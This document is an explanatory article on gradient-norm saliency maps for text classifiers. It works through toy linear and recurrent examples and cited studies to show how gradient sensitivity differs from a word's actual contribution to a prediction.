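# Gradient-norm saliency maps for text classifiers and their failures as explanations

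## How a gradient saliency map of a text is computed

A saliency map of a text is a set of scores, one for each word or piece of a word. Software usually displays the scores as highlighting, with stronger colour for higher scores. Each map is computed for one output of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as positive and negative film reviews. A gradient-norm map, one of many kinds, scores each word by how steeply that output changes as the numbers representing the word change slightly. The calculation takes little computation and works on almost any neural network. People often take the strongly coloured words to be the reason for the classification. Whether this is justified depends on what the scores measure, which depends on details of the calculation.

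### From words to a probability

A neural network operates on numbers, so the text must first be converted into them. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The classifier's first layer stores a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. An embedding is typically a few hundred numbers long, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (Tixier, 2017) gives the example of a model whose training data included "president" but not "Obama". If the two embeddings are close together, what the model learned about "president" carries over to "Obama".

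After this lookup, a text is a table with one row of numbers per token. The later layers multiply the numbers by weights, add them up and pass the sums through simple nonlinear functions, over and over, until one number per class remains. That number is the logit of the class, a raw score with no upper or lower limit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

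pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

With only two classes, a single logit z is enough. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts it to the probability of one class, and the other class has probability 1 − p. As Tixier points out, this is a two-class softmax in which one of the logits always equals zero, so z = 2 again gives 0.88. Some of the choices described below matter for only one of the two designs.

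The computation also involves the loss, which during training measures how far the probabilities are from the correct label. The usual loss for classifiers is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. It is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Computing a saliency map after training doesn't change the weights.

### Derivatives and the backward pass

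A derivative is a rate of change. If raising one number in one embedding by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, the derivative of the logit with respect to that number is about 3. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input number. It describes the classifier only near the given text. When the input numbers change slightly, the logit changes by roughly the sum of each change times its derivative. This first-order approximation can be badly wrong for larger changes.

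A review of 200 tokens with embeddings of length 300 has 60,000 such derivatives. Backpropagation finds them all in one backward pass, whereas nudging each number and rerunning the classifier would take 60,000 runs. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, using the chain rule to combine the derivatives already found for the layer above with the derivatives of the layer itself. Every neural network toolkit includes backpropagation because training uses it to find the derivatives with respect to the weights. For a saliency map, the same routine computes the derivatives with respect to the embeddings instead.

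The whole procedure is then short.

1. Run the classifier forward on the text and keep the intermediate values.
2. Choose one output number, f, for the map to be about. The logit of the predicted class is a common choice.
3. Run one backward pass from f to the embedding layer. For each token this yields a vector of derivatives, as long as the token's embedding.
4. Reduce each vector to one number by taking its length, and colour the text accordingly.

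In symbols, the score of the i-th token is

sᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖₂

where xᵢ is the embedding at position i, ∂f/∂xᵢ is the vector of derivatives of f with respect to the numbers in xᵢ, and the double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the L2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length: square the entries, add them, take the square root. A derivative vector of (3, 4) has a norm of 5. A word that occurs twice gets two scores, since the derivatives belong to positions in the text. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, use exactly this formula, with f as the logit of the predicted class, on BERT (a language network that Google released in 2018, and which researchers often adapt into classifiers) and two of its smaller relatives.

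If the embedding of token i moves a tiny distance ε and everything else stays fixed, the output changes by at most ε times the gradient norm sᵢ. It changes by that much only when the move is straight along the gradient, so the score is a worst case over all directions. Most of those directions lead to points in the embedding space that don't correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

The length of a gradient is never negative, so the map cannot separate words that push the output up from words that push it down. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) points out this limitation, and *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a newsgroup message about space. Under a signed method tested in that paper, the word "ride" counted strongly against every class except motorcycles.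 The gradient map for those other classes still highlighted "ride", though only faintly.

### Choices that change the map

The backward pass gives one derivative for each dimension of a token's embedding, so a saliency map needs a rule for combining them into one score per token. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) calls this rule a composition scheme. Besides the L2 norm, the options include the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, and the L∞ norm, which takes the largest absolute value. Some researchers have used the plain mean, signs included. The choice can change which token ranks higher. If a toy classifier with two-dimensional embeddings gives token A the derivatives (3, −3) and token B (5, 0), the L1 norm ranks A higher (6 against 5), but the L2 norm ranks B higher (5 against about 4.2).

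| Rule | Token A | Token B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 4.24 | 5 | B |
| L1 norm | 6 | 5 | A |
| L∞ norm | 3 | 5 | B |
| Plain mean | 0 | 2.5 | B |

The rules disagree about which token comes first. The plain mean gives token A a score of zero because its two derivatives cancel, although the output is quite sensitive to that token. Taking the mean of the absolute values avoids the cancellation and ranks tokens as the L1 norm does, since it is the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found that earlier work had used all of these except the L∞ norm. In their experiments, the choice between a norm and a plain mean made a very large difference.

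A mathematical reason to prefer the L2 norm is that rotating the embedding space doesn't change it. If an engineer rotates the whole space and builds the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights, the classifier's outputs and all L2 scores stay the same, while L1 scores and means generally change. But this holds only for rotations, and L2 scores still depend partly on the scale of each number in the embeddings. If the engineer instead doubles the first number in every embedding and halves the weights that multiply it, the outputs again stay the same, but the derivatives become (1.5, −3) for token A and (2.5, 0) for token B. The L2 scores are then 3.35 and 2.5, so token A scores higher than token B instead of lower.

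The choice of f matters too. For a classifier with a single logit z and a sigmoid, the chain rule shows what happens when one switches from the logit to the probability. The slope of the sigmoid at z is p(1 − p), so

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

and the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token in the text. At p = 0.9 it equals 0.09. Tokens that scored 5 and 2 on the logit score 0.45 and 0.18 on the probability, in the same order and the same proportion, and once the software has scaled the colours to the highest score the two maps are identical. The loss works the same way, since it too is a function of z alone. So does a switch from the positive class to the negative one: the probability of the negative class falls exactly as fast as the other rises, and the norm ignores the sign. Bastings and colleagues, whose classifiers have this design, duly got the same results from logits and probabilities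 with the L1 and L2 norms.

Scores from different texts are harder to compare. The factor is about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a text that the classifier labels with near certainty gets probability scores about ninety times smaller than a text with the same logit scores at p = 0.9.

With a separate logit for each class, the ranking within a text can change as well. The derivative of the softmax probability of class k is

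∂pₖ/∂xᵢ = pₖ · (∂zₖ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

and the part in brackets compares the derivative of the class's own logit with the average over all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Consider a news classifier that gives sport a probability of 0.6, politics 0.3 and business 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that each embedding is a single number. The derivatives of the three logits are 3, 3 and 2 for one token, and 2, 0 and −1 for another. On the sport logit the first token wins, 3 against 2. On the sport probability it scores 0.6 × (3 − 2.9) = 0.06, and the second token scores 0.6 × (2 − 1.1) = 0.54. A nudge to the first token moves all three logits nearly in step, and the softmax responds only to the differences between them.

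Neither the logit nor the probability of a class is the correct output to differentiate in general. The probability of a class can rise because the other classes' scores fall, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw class score when they generated images typical of a class. Bastings and colleagues mention the opposing argument that a probability carries information about a class's standing relative to the rest, which a single logit lacks. The loss for class k ranks tokens exactly as the probability of class k does, because it is a function of that probability alone. The class must also be chosen. Das and colleagues use the predicted class, while other work uses the correct one, so the maps show different quantities when the classifier is wrong.

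*Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a recent paper on such methods for language models, observes that all the earlier gradient methods it reviews explain a single number. When the classifier is a general language model that answers in words, somebody has to construct that number. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that rates clinical risk as HIGH or LOW. The researchers added up the probabilities of all the spelling variants of each answer and took the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals. (They then multiplied the gradient by the activations inside the network, so their scores carry a sign, unlike the norm.)

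Many tokenizers split a rare word into several tokens, but a reader wants a single colour for the word, so the tokens' scores have to be combined. Suppose a word's two pieces score 3 and 4. Their sum is 7, their maximum 4 and their mean 3.5. Treating both derivative vectors as one long vector gives a joint norm of 5, the square root of 9 + 16. If the neighbouring word is a single token with a score of 4.5, the split word ranks higher under the sum and the joint norm, and lower under the maximum and the mean. Sums tend to favour words that the tokenizer has cut into many pieces. Arras and colleagues use the square of the L2 norm, which leaves the ranking of single tokens unchanged and allows the scores for a group of inputs to be added.

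### From images to text

Measuring a network's sensitivity to its inputs is older than modern deep learning; Arras and colleagues cite work from 1995. The current method comes from image recognition. Simonyan and colleagues had trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and wanted to know which pixels mattered for a given category. They reasoned that if a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image its class score is approximately a weighted sum, with the score's derivatives with respect to the pixels as the weights. If a pixel's derivative is large, a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Each pixel of a colour image has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and they kept the largest in absolute value.

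The maps tended to be brightest on the object in the image. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition, and the correct answer was missing from their five guesses for 46.4% of the test images. The winner, with an error of 29.9%, had trained on the positions of the objects. Simonyan and colleagues' network had learned only from category labels, and much of the maps' appeal was that they located objects with almost no extra work.

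Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied the idea to film reviews. They computed the loss against the opposite of the network's own prediction and took its derivative with respect to each word's embedding. They then scored the word by the absolute value of the dot product of that derivative and the embedding, rather than by the gradient norm. This was an early form of what is now called gradient times input. They scored sentences in the same way and kept the top fifth of each review. A separate, simple classifier labelled these extracts correctly 82.84% of the time, compared with 83.04% for the full reviews and 73.20% for sentences picked at random.

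Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the absolute value of each derivative and plotted the values in a grid, with a row for each word and a column for each embedding dimension. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" was the bright one in all three networks they tried. They defined the score on the logit of the correct class, but their sentiment plots show derivatives of the loss. A year later, Arras and colleagues reduced each word's derivatives to their squared L2 norm, which is essentially the method used for text today. They used it as a baseline for the signed method they favoured.

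The technique spread because it needs only one backward pass, with no retraining, human annotation or changes to the network. Free software packages now offer it ready-made. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people often consider gradient methods more faithful than maps of attention (the weights with which a network mixes information between tokens), because gradients directly track the model's sensitivity to its inputs. Gradients do track this sensitivity, but whether "faithful" ought to mean sensitivity of this kind is still an open question.

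### Faithfulness, plausibility and what "important" means

The standard terms, plausibility and faithfulness, come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse them. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. They add that people's opinions of a highlight can measure only plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also expect every method to have counterexamples, because explanations simplify, so they prefer to ask how faithful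 a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input.

Researchers commonly measure plausibility by comparing a map with words that people have marked as important, but which words people mark depends on how the task defines "important". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, paid online workers to mark words in film reviews under several wordings of the task. When asked for words that support the reviewer's sentiment, workers marked 36% of the text on average. They marked the least text under the most precise wording, when asked for words whose removal would lower their confidence in the sentiment.

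Statements about a word's importance to a classifier are vague in the same way. A causal reading makes them precise by defining importance as the effect on the output of a stated change to the input, which statisticians call an intervention. Until the intervention is specified, a word's importance has no definite value. In "a good film", one could replace "good" with "bad" or "great", or delete it. These changes will most likely move a sentiment classifier's output by very different amounts, and each amount is a valid measure of a different effect. *Null importance* (2026) argues that, across machine learning, methods that disagree about a feature may be measuring different effects, and that a relevant feature can score low because other features carry the same information. For example, in a review that calls a film both "superb" and "excellent", deleting either word alone may change the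 output very little.

Even removal, the intervention most people have in mind, requires a convention for what replaces the missing part, because most models need a complete set of inputs (*Explaining by Removing*, 2020). For example, deleting "is" from "This movie is great" leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great" (*Finding Structure in Language Models*, 2024). One can instead replace the word with an all-zero embedding or a padding token, or average over sampled substitutes, and each convention defines a different removal effect. A weaker standard, which *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) calls order-faithfulness, requires only that an explanation correctly order the effects of any two stated interventions, even if it gets their sizes wrong.

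Two widely used alternatives to gradients score tokens by changing the text. LIME runs the classifier on many copies of the text with random words masked out, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses its weights as scores. SHAP, which draws on game theory, estimates how much the output changes on average when a token is added to different combinations of the other tokens. Both methods have drawbacks, which Madsen, Reddy and Chandar explain in their survey. Calculating SHAP scores exactly would require covering every combination of tokens, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra token. The classifier also has to give sensible outputs for texts full of gaps. For LIME, Bastings and colleagues used between 100 and 3,000 altered copies per text.

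The gradient norm also corresponds to an extremely small change to one embedding, in whichever direction changes the output most. Replacing a token, by contrast, moves its embedding a definite distance in a definite direction. Suppose a token's derivative vector is (3, 4), so its score is 5. If the neutral replacement lies at a distance of 1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the first-order estimate of the change in output is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If it lies equally far away in the direction (0.8, −0.6), the estimate is zero, although the score is still 5. Even these estimates may be far off, since real replacements are rarely small steps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, raise this objection to attribution methods in general, which they say often measure local sensitivity rather than the effect of a change that a person would care about.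 Their remedy is to train the language model on texts with masked positions from the start, so that a mask has a learned meaning, "no information here", and a text with a word removed is an ordinary input for the model.

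## A linear classifier in which every word gets the same score

The gap between how steeply an output responds to a word and how much the word did to produce it shows up even in a classifier small enough to work through by hand. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. To classify a text, the program adds up the embeddings of its tokens and takes the dot product of the total with a fixed weight vector, w = (2, −1):

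f = w · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The result f is the logit. The classifier labels the text a positive review if f is above zero and a negative review if f is below zero. The text is "the plot is dull". The embeddings are (0.1, 0.1) for "the", (0.2, 0.3) for "plot", (0, 0.1) for "is" and (−1, 1) for "dull".

Because the classifier is linear, the logit is the sum of one part per token, w · xᵢ. For "dull", this part is 2 × (−1) − 1 × 1 = −3. The same calculation gives 0.1 for "the", 0.1 for "plot" and −0.1 for "is". The four parts add up to −2.9, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.05 that the review is positive. Deleting "dull" leaves a logit of 0.1 and changes the prediction to positive. Deleting any other word changes the logit by only 0.1.

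Raising the first number of any token's embedding by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02, and raising the second number by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. These changes are the same for every token because the classifier multiplies every embedding by the same w. Each token therefore has the gradient (2, −1), and its score is the norm of that gradient, √(4 + 1), or about 2.24.

| Token | Embedding | Contribution to the logit | Logit after deletion | Gradient norm |
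|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | −3.0 | 2.24 |
| plot | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 | −3.0 | 2.24 |
| is | (0, 0.1) | −0.1 | −2.8 | 2.24 |
| dull | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0.1 | 2.24 |

The saliency map colours the whole sentence evenly. Other rules for combining the derivatives also give every token the same score. The L1 norm gives 3, the L∞ norm gives 2, and the plain mean gives 0.5. Differentiating the probability instead of the logit multiplies all four scores by about 0.05. The map doesn't depend on the text. Replacing "dull" with "superb", at (1, −1), raises the logit to 3.1 and changes the label, but all four scores are still 2.24.

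### Sensitivity and contribution

The score of 2.24 is a correct measurement. Moving the embedding of "the" a distance of 1 in the direction of w, from (0.1, 0.1) to about (0.99, −0.35), raises the logit by 2.24, and the same move applied to "dull" raises it by the same amount. Raising the logit from −2.9 to zero takes a move of about 1.3 for any token. The even colouring is accurate because the logit is equally sensitive to a move at every position.

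The gradient norm measures the classifier's sensitivity to a token, which is the most the output could change per unit of movement in the embedding. A token's contribution is what its presence adds to the output, and it depends on where the embedding lies. A word with the embedding (1, 2) would contribute 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Inserting or deleting it any number of times would not change the logit, yet its gradient norm would be 2.24, the same as every other word's.

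Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, draw the same distinction for language models, and say that whether a word mattered for a prediction depends on its actual input vector as well as on the model's sensitivity. (They reserve the word "saliency" for contribution, which can confuse readers, because most other work also uses it for plain gradients.)

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a linear formula for the capital that two investments produce in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If somebody puts 20,000 into the first and 500 into the second, the first accounts for 21,000 of the final capital and the second for 5,000. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, rank the investments in the opposite order. They are useful for deciding where to invest one more unit of money, but they don't explain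 how much of the final capital came from each investment.

### Evidence for and against

The norm discards the signs of the derivatives, but in this example those signs carry no information about the words. Both "dull" and "superb" have the gradient (2, −1), though "dull" lowers the logit by 3 and "superb" raises it by 3. The sign of a word's effect appears only when one combines the gradient with the word's embedding.

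A score that measured the size of each word's contribution perfectly would still mislead without the sign. In the text "superb dull plot", the words contribute 3, −3 and 0.1. Colouring them by absolute value makes "superb" and "dull" equally strong, so a reader who knows that the classifier called the text positive might take both words as reasons for the label. But their contributions cancel, and the 0.1 from "plot" determines the label.

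*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) calls a method qualitatively faithful if its scores show whether each input raises or lowers the output, and quantitatively faithful if they show by how much. A method whose scores are never negative cannot be qualitatively faithful.

Bastings and colleagues show the practical consequence with a film review that they ran through a BERT sentiment classifier. The token "eastwood" received the highest score in the text under the gradient norm and the lowest under both LIME and a signed gradient method. They remark that a developer who suspected the classifier of associating certain names with a label would probably not know whether this example supported the suspicion.

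### Gradient times input

The signed method in that comparison was gradient times input, the dot product of gradient and embedding that Denil and colleagues used, but with its sign kept:

cᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ

In the toy classifier the gradient is w, so gradient times input gives each token a score of w · xᵢ, which is exactly the token's contribution to the logit. The four scores are 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −3, and they add up to the logit, a property called completeness. The four gradient norms add up to 8.94, which doesn't correspond to anything the classifier computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that raw gradients lack completeness in general, and that gradient times input has it only for linear models.

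No other rule for scoring the tokens could both match the gradient norm and add up to the logit. In a linear model, the gradient norm depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, while the logit varies. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves more generally that no saliency method can satisfy both completeness and a formal condition for local importance. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), any method that satisfies completeness and two further conditions must, on a smooth model, equal gradient times input plus a remainder.

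"Exact" needs two qualifications. The first is that the match depends on how a word is removed. If the toy classifier averaged the embeddings instead of adding them, the gradient of each token would be w/4 and the contribution of "the" would be 0.025. Replacing "the" with zeros would lower the logit by 0.025. Deleting it would lower the logit by 0.275, from −0.725 to −1, because "dull" would make up a third of the average rather than a quarter. Gradient times input matches the effect of replacing a word with the zero vector. It matches the effect of deleting the word only when the two effects are equal, as they are when the classifier sums the embeddings.

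The other qualification is that the zero vector may have no special meaning. Suppose an engineer adds (1, −1) to every embedding and makes the classifier subtract it before taking the sum. Every output stays the same. But "dull", the word that decided the label, is now at (0, 0), so gradient times input ranks it last with a score of zero, while "the", "plot" and "is" get 3.1, 3.1 and 2.9.

This shift doesn't affect the gradient norm, because adding a constant to the input doesn't change any derivative. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks for handwritten digits that differed only in whether pixel values ran from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, and their raw gradients gave identical maps. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the embedding and a chosen baseline repairs gradient times input. With the baseline (1, −1), the scores for the shifted classifier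 return to 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −3. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines a feature's contribution in a linear model as its share of the change in output from a stated baseline.

### Are gradients faithful for linear models?

Researchers often treat gradient explanations of linear models as beyond dispute. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) notes that a linear model's coefficients are its partial derivatives and treats them as the attribution. Simonyan and colleagues started from the same idea to justify their image saliency maps.

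The statement is true of the gradient vector together with the input. In a linear model the first-order approximation has no error, so the gradient predicts the effect of any change, however large. Replacing "dull" with "the" moves the embedding by (1.1, −0.9), which raises the logit by exactly 2 × 1.1 + 0.9 = 3.1. A gradient-norm map keeps only the number 2.24, which is not enough to calculate that increase.

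Simonyan and colleagues' argument looks better for images than for text because a linear image model has a separate weight for each pixel. The weights at least distinguish one pixel from another, although a pixel with the value zero adds nothing to the score however large its weight. A classifier that sums embeddings applies the same weights at every position. The words "dull" and "the" differ only in their embeddings, which the gradient doesn't contain.

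We can also write the toy classifier as a function of word counts instead of embeddings. The logit is then the sum of each word's count times its weight, which is 0.1 for "the" and −3 for "dull". The derivative with respect to the count of "dull" is −3, the largest in the text by absolute value. So the same classifier, with the same outputs, yields a useless gradient map or a good one depending on whether we treat embeddings or counts as its input. The common statement is nearly right for counts, since most words in a short text occur once and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, but saliency maps of neural networks use embeddings.

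*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* gives a more careful formulation, in which local and global attribution (roughly sensitivity and contribution) are different tasks that "only converge when the model is linear". But even in the paper's own linear investment formula, the derivatives and the contributions can rank the two investments in opposite orders. The tasks converge only in the sense that the contributions can be calculated exactly from the gradient and the input.

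### The case for the norm

Defenders of plain gradients can reply that sensitivity is worth knowing in itself. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) uses a linear example to argue against the contribution methods. For f = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), the gradient is (1, −1). Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives (1, 1), because each input contributes 1 to the output of 2. But moving the input in the direction (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged, so a scientist who wants to influence the outcome would learn more from the gradient.

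This is a good argument for the gradient vector but a weaker one for the norm, which discards the direction the argument depends on. The norm still gives an upper limit on the effect of a small disturbance, which is useful for checking how stable a classification is.

The other reply is that the toy classifier is unusually unkind to the norm. In a deep network the gradient differs from token to token and changes with the context, so the map is rarely flat. How much this helps follows from the definition of the dot product:

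(∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖ × ‖xᵢ‖ × cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. The gradient norm is one of three factors. In the toy classifier it is the same for all tokens, and the other two account for all the differences: for "dull" the product is 2.24 × 1.41 × (−0.95), and for "the" it is 2.24 × 0.14 × 0.32.

Suppose instead that the classifier multiplies each embedding by a weight that depends on its position, 0.7 for the last word and 0.1 for the others. The norm is then 1.57 for "dull" and 0.22 for every other token, so the map correctly highlights "dull". If "plot" gets the weight of 0.7 and "dull" gets 0.1, the map highlights "plot", which contributes 0.07, while "dull" contributes −0.3 and still decides the label. The norm measures how strongly the classifier weights a position. It is highest for the decisive word when the classifier gives that word a large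 weight, and trained networks may often do so. Bastings and colleagues defend the norm on such practical grounds, since it beat gradient times input at finding planted cues in BERT, though some researchers dismiss it for lacking a sign.

How much sensitivity and importance differ in practice therefore has to be tested by experiment. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) did this in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They accept that gradients reveal sensitivity, which is true by definition, but they found empirically that gradients do not necessarily identify the features important to a model's prediction. The arithmetic on "the plot is dull" already shows this for one artificial model, and their finding leaves open how often it happens.

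Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) later measured the gap in forecasting rather than text. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, they trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. The system's state traces a path with two lobes. Between the lobes, a tiny change in two of the three inputs can decide which lobe comes next, so the gradients there are large. But both inputs are close to zero in that region, so gradient times input scores them low.

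Across 500 sampled states, the signed gradients were almost uncorrelated with the scores from gradient times input and related methods (between −0.08 and 0.02). Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues also calculated sensitivities and contributions without the network, and these split into the same groups. The disagreement therefore comes from the definitions and would persist with a perfect network. Ignoring signs, as a norm does, raised the correlations to at most 0.35.

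## A negative sentence whose decisive clause gets low scores

In one of the earliest uses of saliency maps on text, Li and colleagues gave three neural networks the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simplest network correctly classified it as very negative, but its saliency map highlighted only the second clause, which praises the film.

### Three networks, three maps

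Li and colleagues trained the networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Every sentence and every phrase inside it has a sentiment label, 215,154 in all, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The networks had therefore learned to judge clauses as well as whole sentences.

All three are recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary of the text so far, the hidden state. Here the state and the embeddings have 60 numbers each. After every word, the simple network computes a new state from the old one and the word's embedding:

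hₜ = tanh(W·hₜ₋₁ + V·xₜ)

W and V are tables of weights, and the tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A softmax layer classifies the text from the final state. The second network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), adds gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. The third network, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the text in both directions.

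| Network | Accuracy, five classes | Accuracy, positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |

On the two-class task the networks are within three percentage points of each other. Their maps of the "though" sentence differ far more. The LSTM emphasised the first clause and strongly dampened the second, while the bidirectional LSTM highlighted both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". (These maps are grids of single derivatives, but a word whose whole row is dark also has a small norm, so the first clause would be dark on a gradient-norm map too.)

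Li and colleagues then gave the simple network only the words "though the plot is interesting", and it confidently classified them as positive. Deleting the first clause had changed the label from very negative to positive. The low-scoring first clause had therefore decided the original label, even though the high-scoring second clause favored a positive one.

They wrote that first derivatives "don't capture all the information we would like to visualize", perhaps because the derivatives only roughly approximate each word's contribution and may not suffice in highly nonlinear cases.

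### How a network can remember a word and give it no slope

Li and colleagues considered vanishing gradients as a possible cause of the low scores. In a recurrent network, the derivative for an early word passes back through every later step and can shrink towards zero. They doubted this explanation because the network got the label right, so information from the first clause must have reached the end. But information from an early word can reach the end even when the derivative for that word is close to zero.

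A network whose state is a single number is enough to demonstrate this. The state starts at zero and updates by hₜ = tanh(3hₜ₋₁ + xₜ). The output is the final state, and values above zero mean "positive". The text is "hate it though interesting", and each word's embedding xₜ is a single number.

| Token | Embedding | State after the token | Gradient norm | Output if the embedding is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
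| hate | −2 | −0.964 | 0.00002 | 0.762 |
| it | 0 | −0.994 | 0.00008 | −0.963 |
| though | 0 | −0.995 | 0.002 | −0.963 |
| interesting | 1 | −0.963 | 0.073 | −0.995 |

The word "hate" drives the state close to −1, and the factor of 3 holds it there, so the network retains the word's effect very well. But tanh is nearly flat near −1. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps between a word and the output, so several small slopes give "hate" a tiny gradient. "Interesting" gets a score about 4,000 times as high. Yet setting "hate" to zero changes the label, while setting "interesting" to zero only makes the output slightly more negative.

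The toy network shows the same pattern as Li and colleagues' case but does not explain it. It would give "hate" a tiny score even if only neutral words followed, whereas Li and colleagues' simple network gave "hate" a high score in "I hate the movie that I saw last night", where the word is equally far from the end. Nobody in these experiments measured how flat the units inside the trained network were, so the cause of the misleading map remains a guess.

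This example is also only one sentence, and there is some evidence that low scores usually mean low influence. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) computed squared gradient norms on Li and colleagues' bidirectional LSTM. Deleting the lowest-scoring words from wrongly classified sentences improved accuracy less than deleting random words did. They concluded that the lowest scores mostly point to words with no influence on the decision. However, they tested the bidirectional network, not the simple one that produced the misleading map.

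Disagreement between gradients and removal effects is not rare on the bidirectional network either. In 2019, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* ranked the network's input words in several ways and deleted them in order of rank. Deleting words by removal effect reached nearly 100% on the paper's scale of accuracy change, while deleting them by gradient times input reached 66%.

### Where slope and removal effect part ways

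In a linear model the gradient predicts the effect of removing a word, but in a nonlinear model either one can be zero while the other is large.

The simplest example is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, which can be written as f = min(1, a). At a = 2 the slope is zero, yet setting a to zero changes the output from 1 to 0.

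Redundant evidence is harder to deal with, because it defeats single removals as well. Take

f = min(1, a + b)

at a = b = 1. The sum is 2, well past the point where the function levels off, so both gradients are zero. Setting a to zero leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and the same holds for b, so removing either input changes nothing. Removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. This is how "superb" and "excellent" could each be dispensable in the same review. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network with the same behaviour to argue against gradients and one-at-a-time removals alike.

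One remedy is to remove words in groups. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained a search procedure to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. They no longer used derivatives, and they called the linear assumption behind the earlier maps "overly strong". They also removed words one at a time and recorded whether the prediction got better or worse. Erasing "revelatory" from the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" greatly improved the prediction. The sign of the change can thus identify a word that opposes the correct label, even in a sentence with two opposed clauses.

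Saturation in the final sigmoid alone doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but saturation earlier in the network does when it affects some tokens more than others, as in the toy network above.

The opposite failure is a steep slope that leads nowhere. For

f = 0.01 sin(1000a)

the derivative is 10 cos(1000a), which is 10 at a = 0. But the function never leaves the range from −0.01 to 0.01, so no change to a, however large, can move the output by more than 0.01 from its value there. Adding this ripple to a plain linear function is enough to spoil the gradient. The function 2a + 0.01 sin(1000a) rises by about 2 between a = 0 and a = 1. Its slope is 12 at a = 0 and −8 at a = 0.00314.

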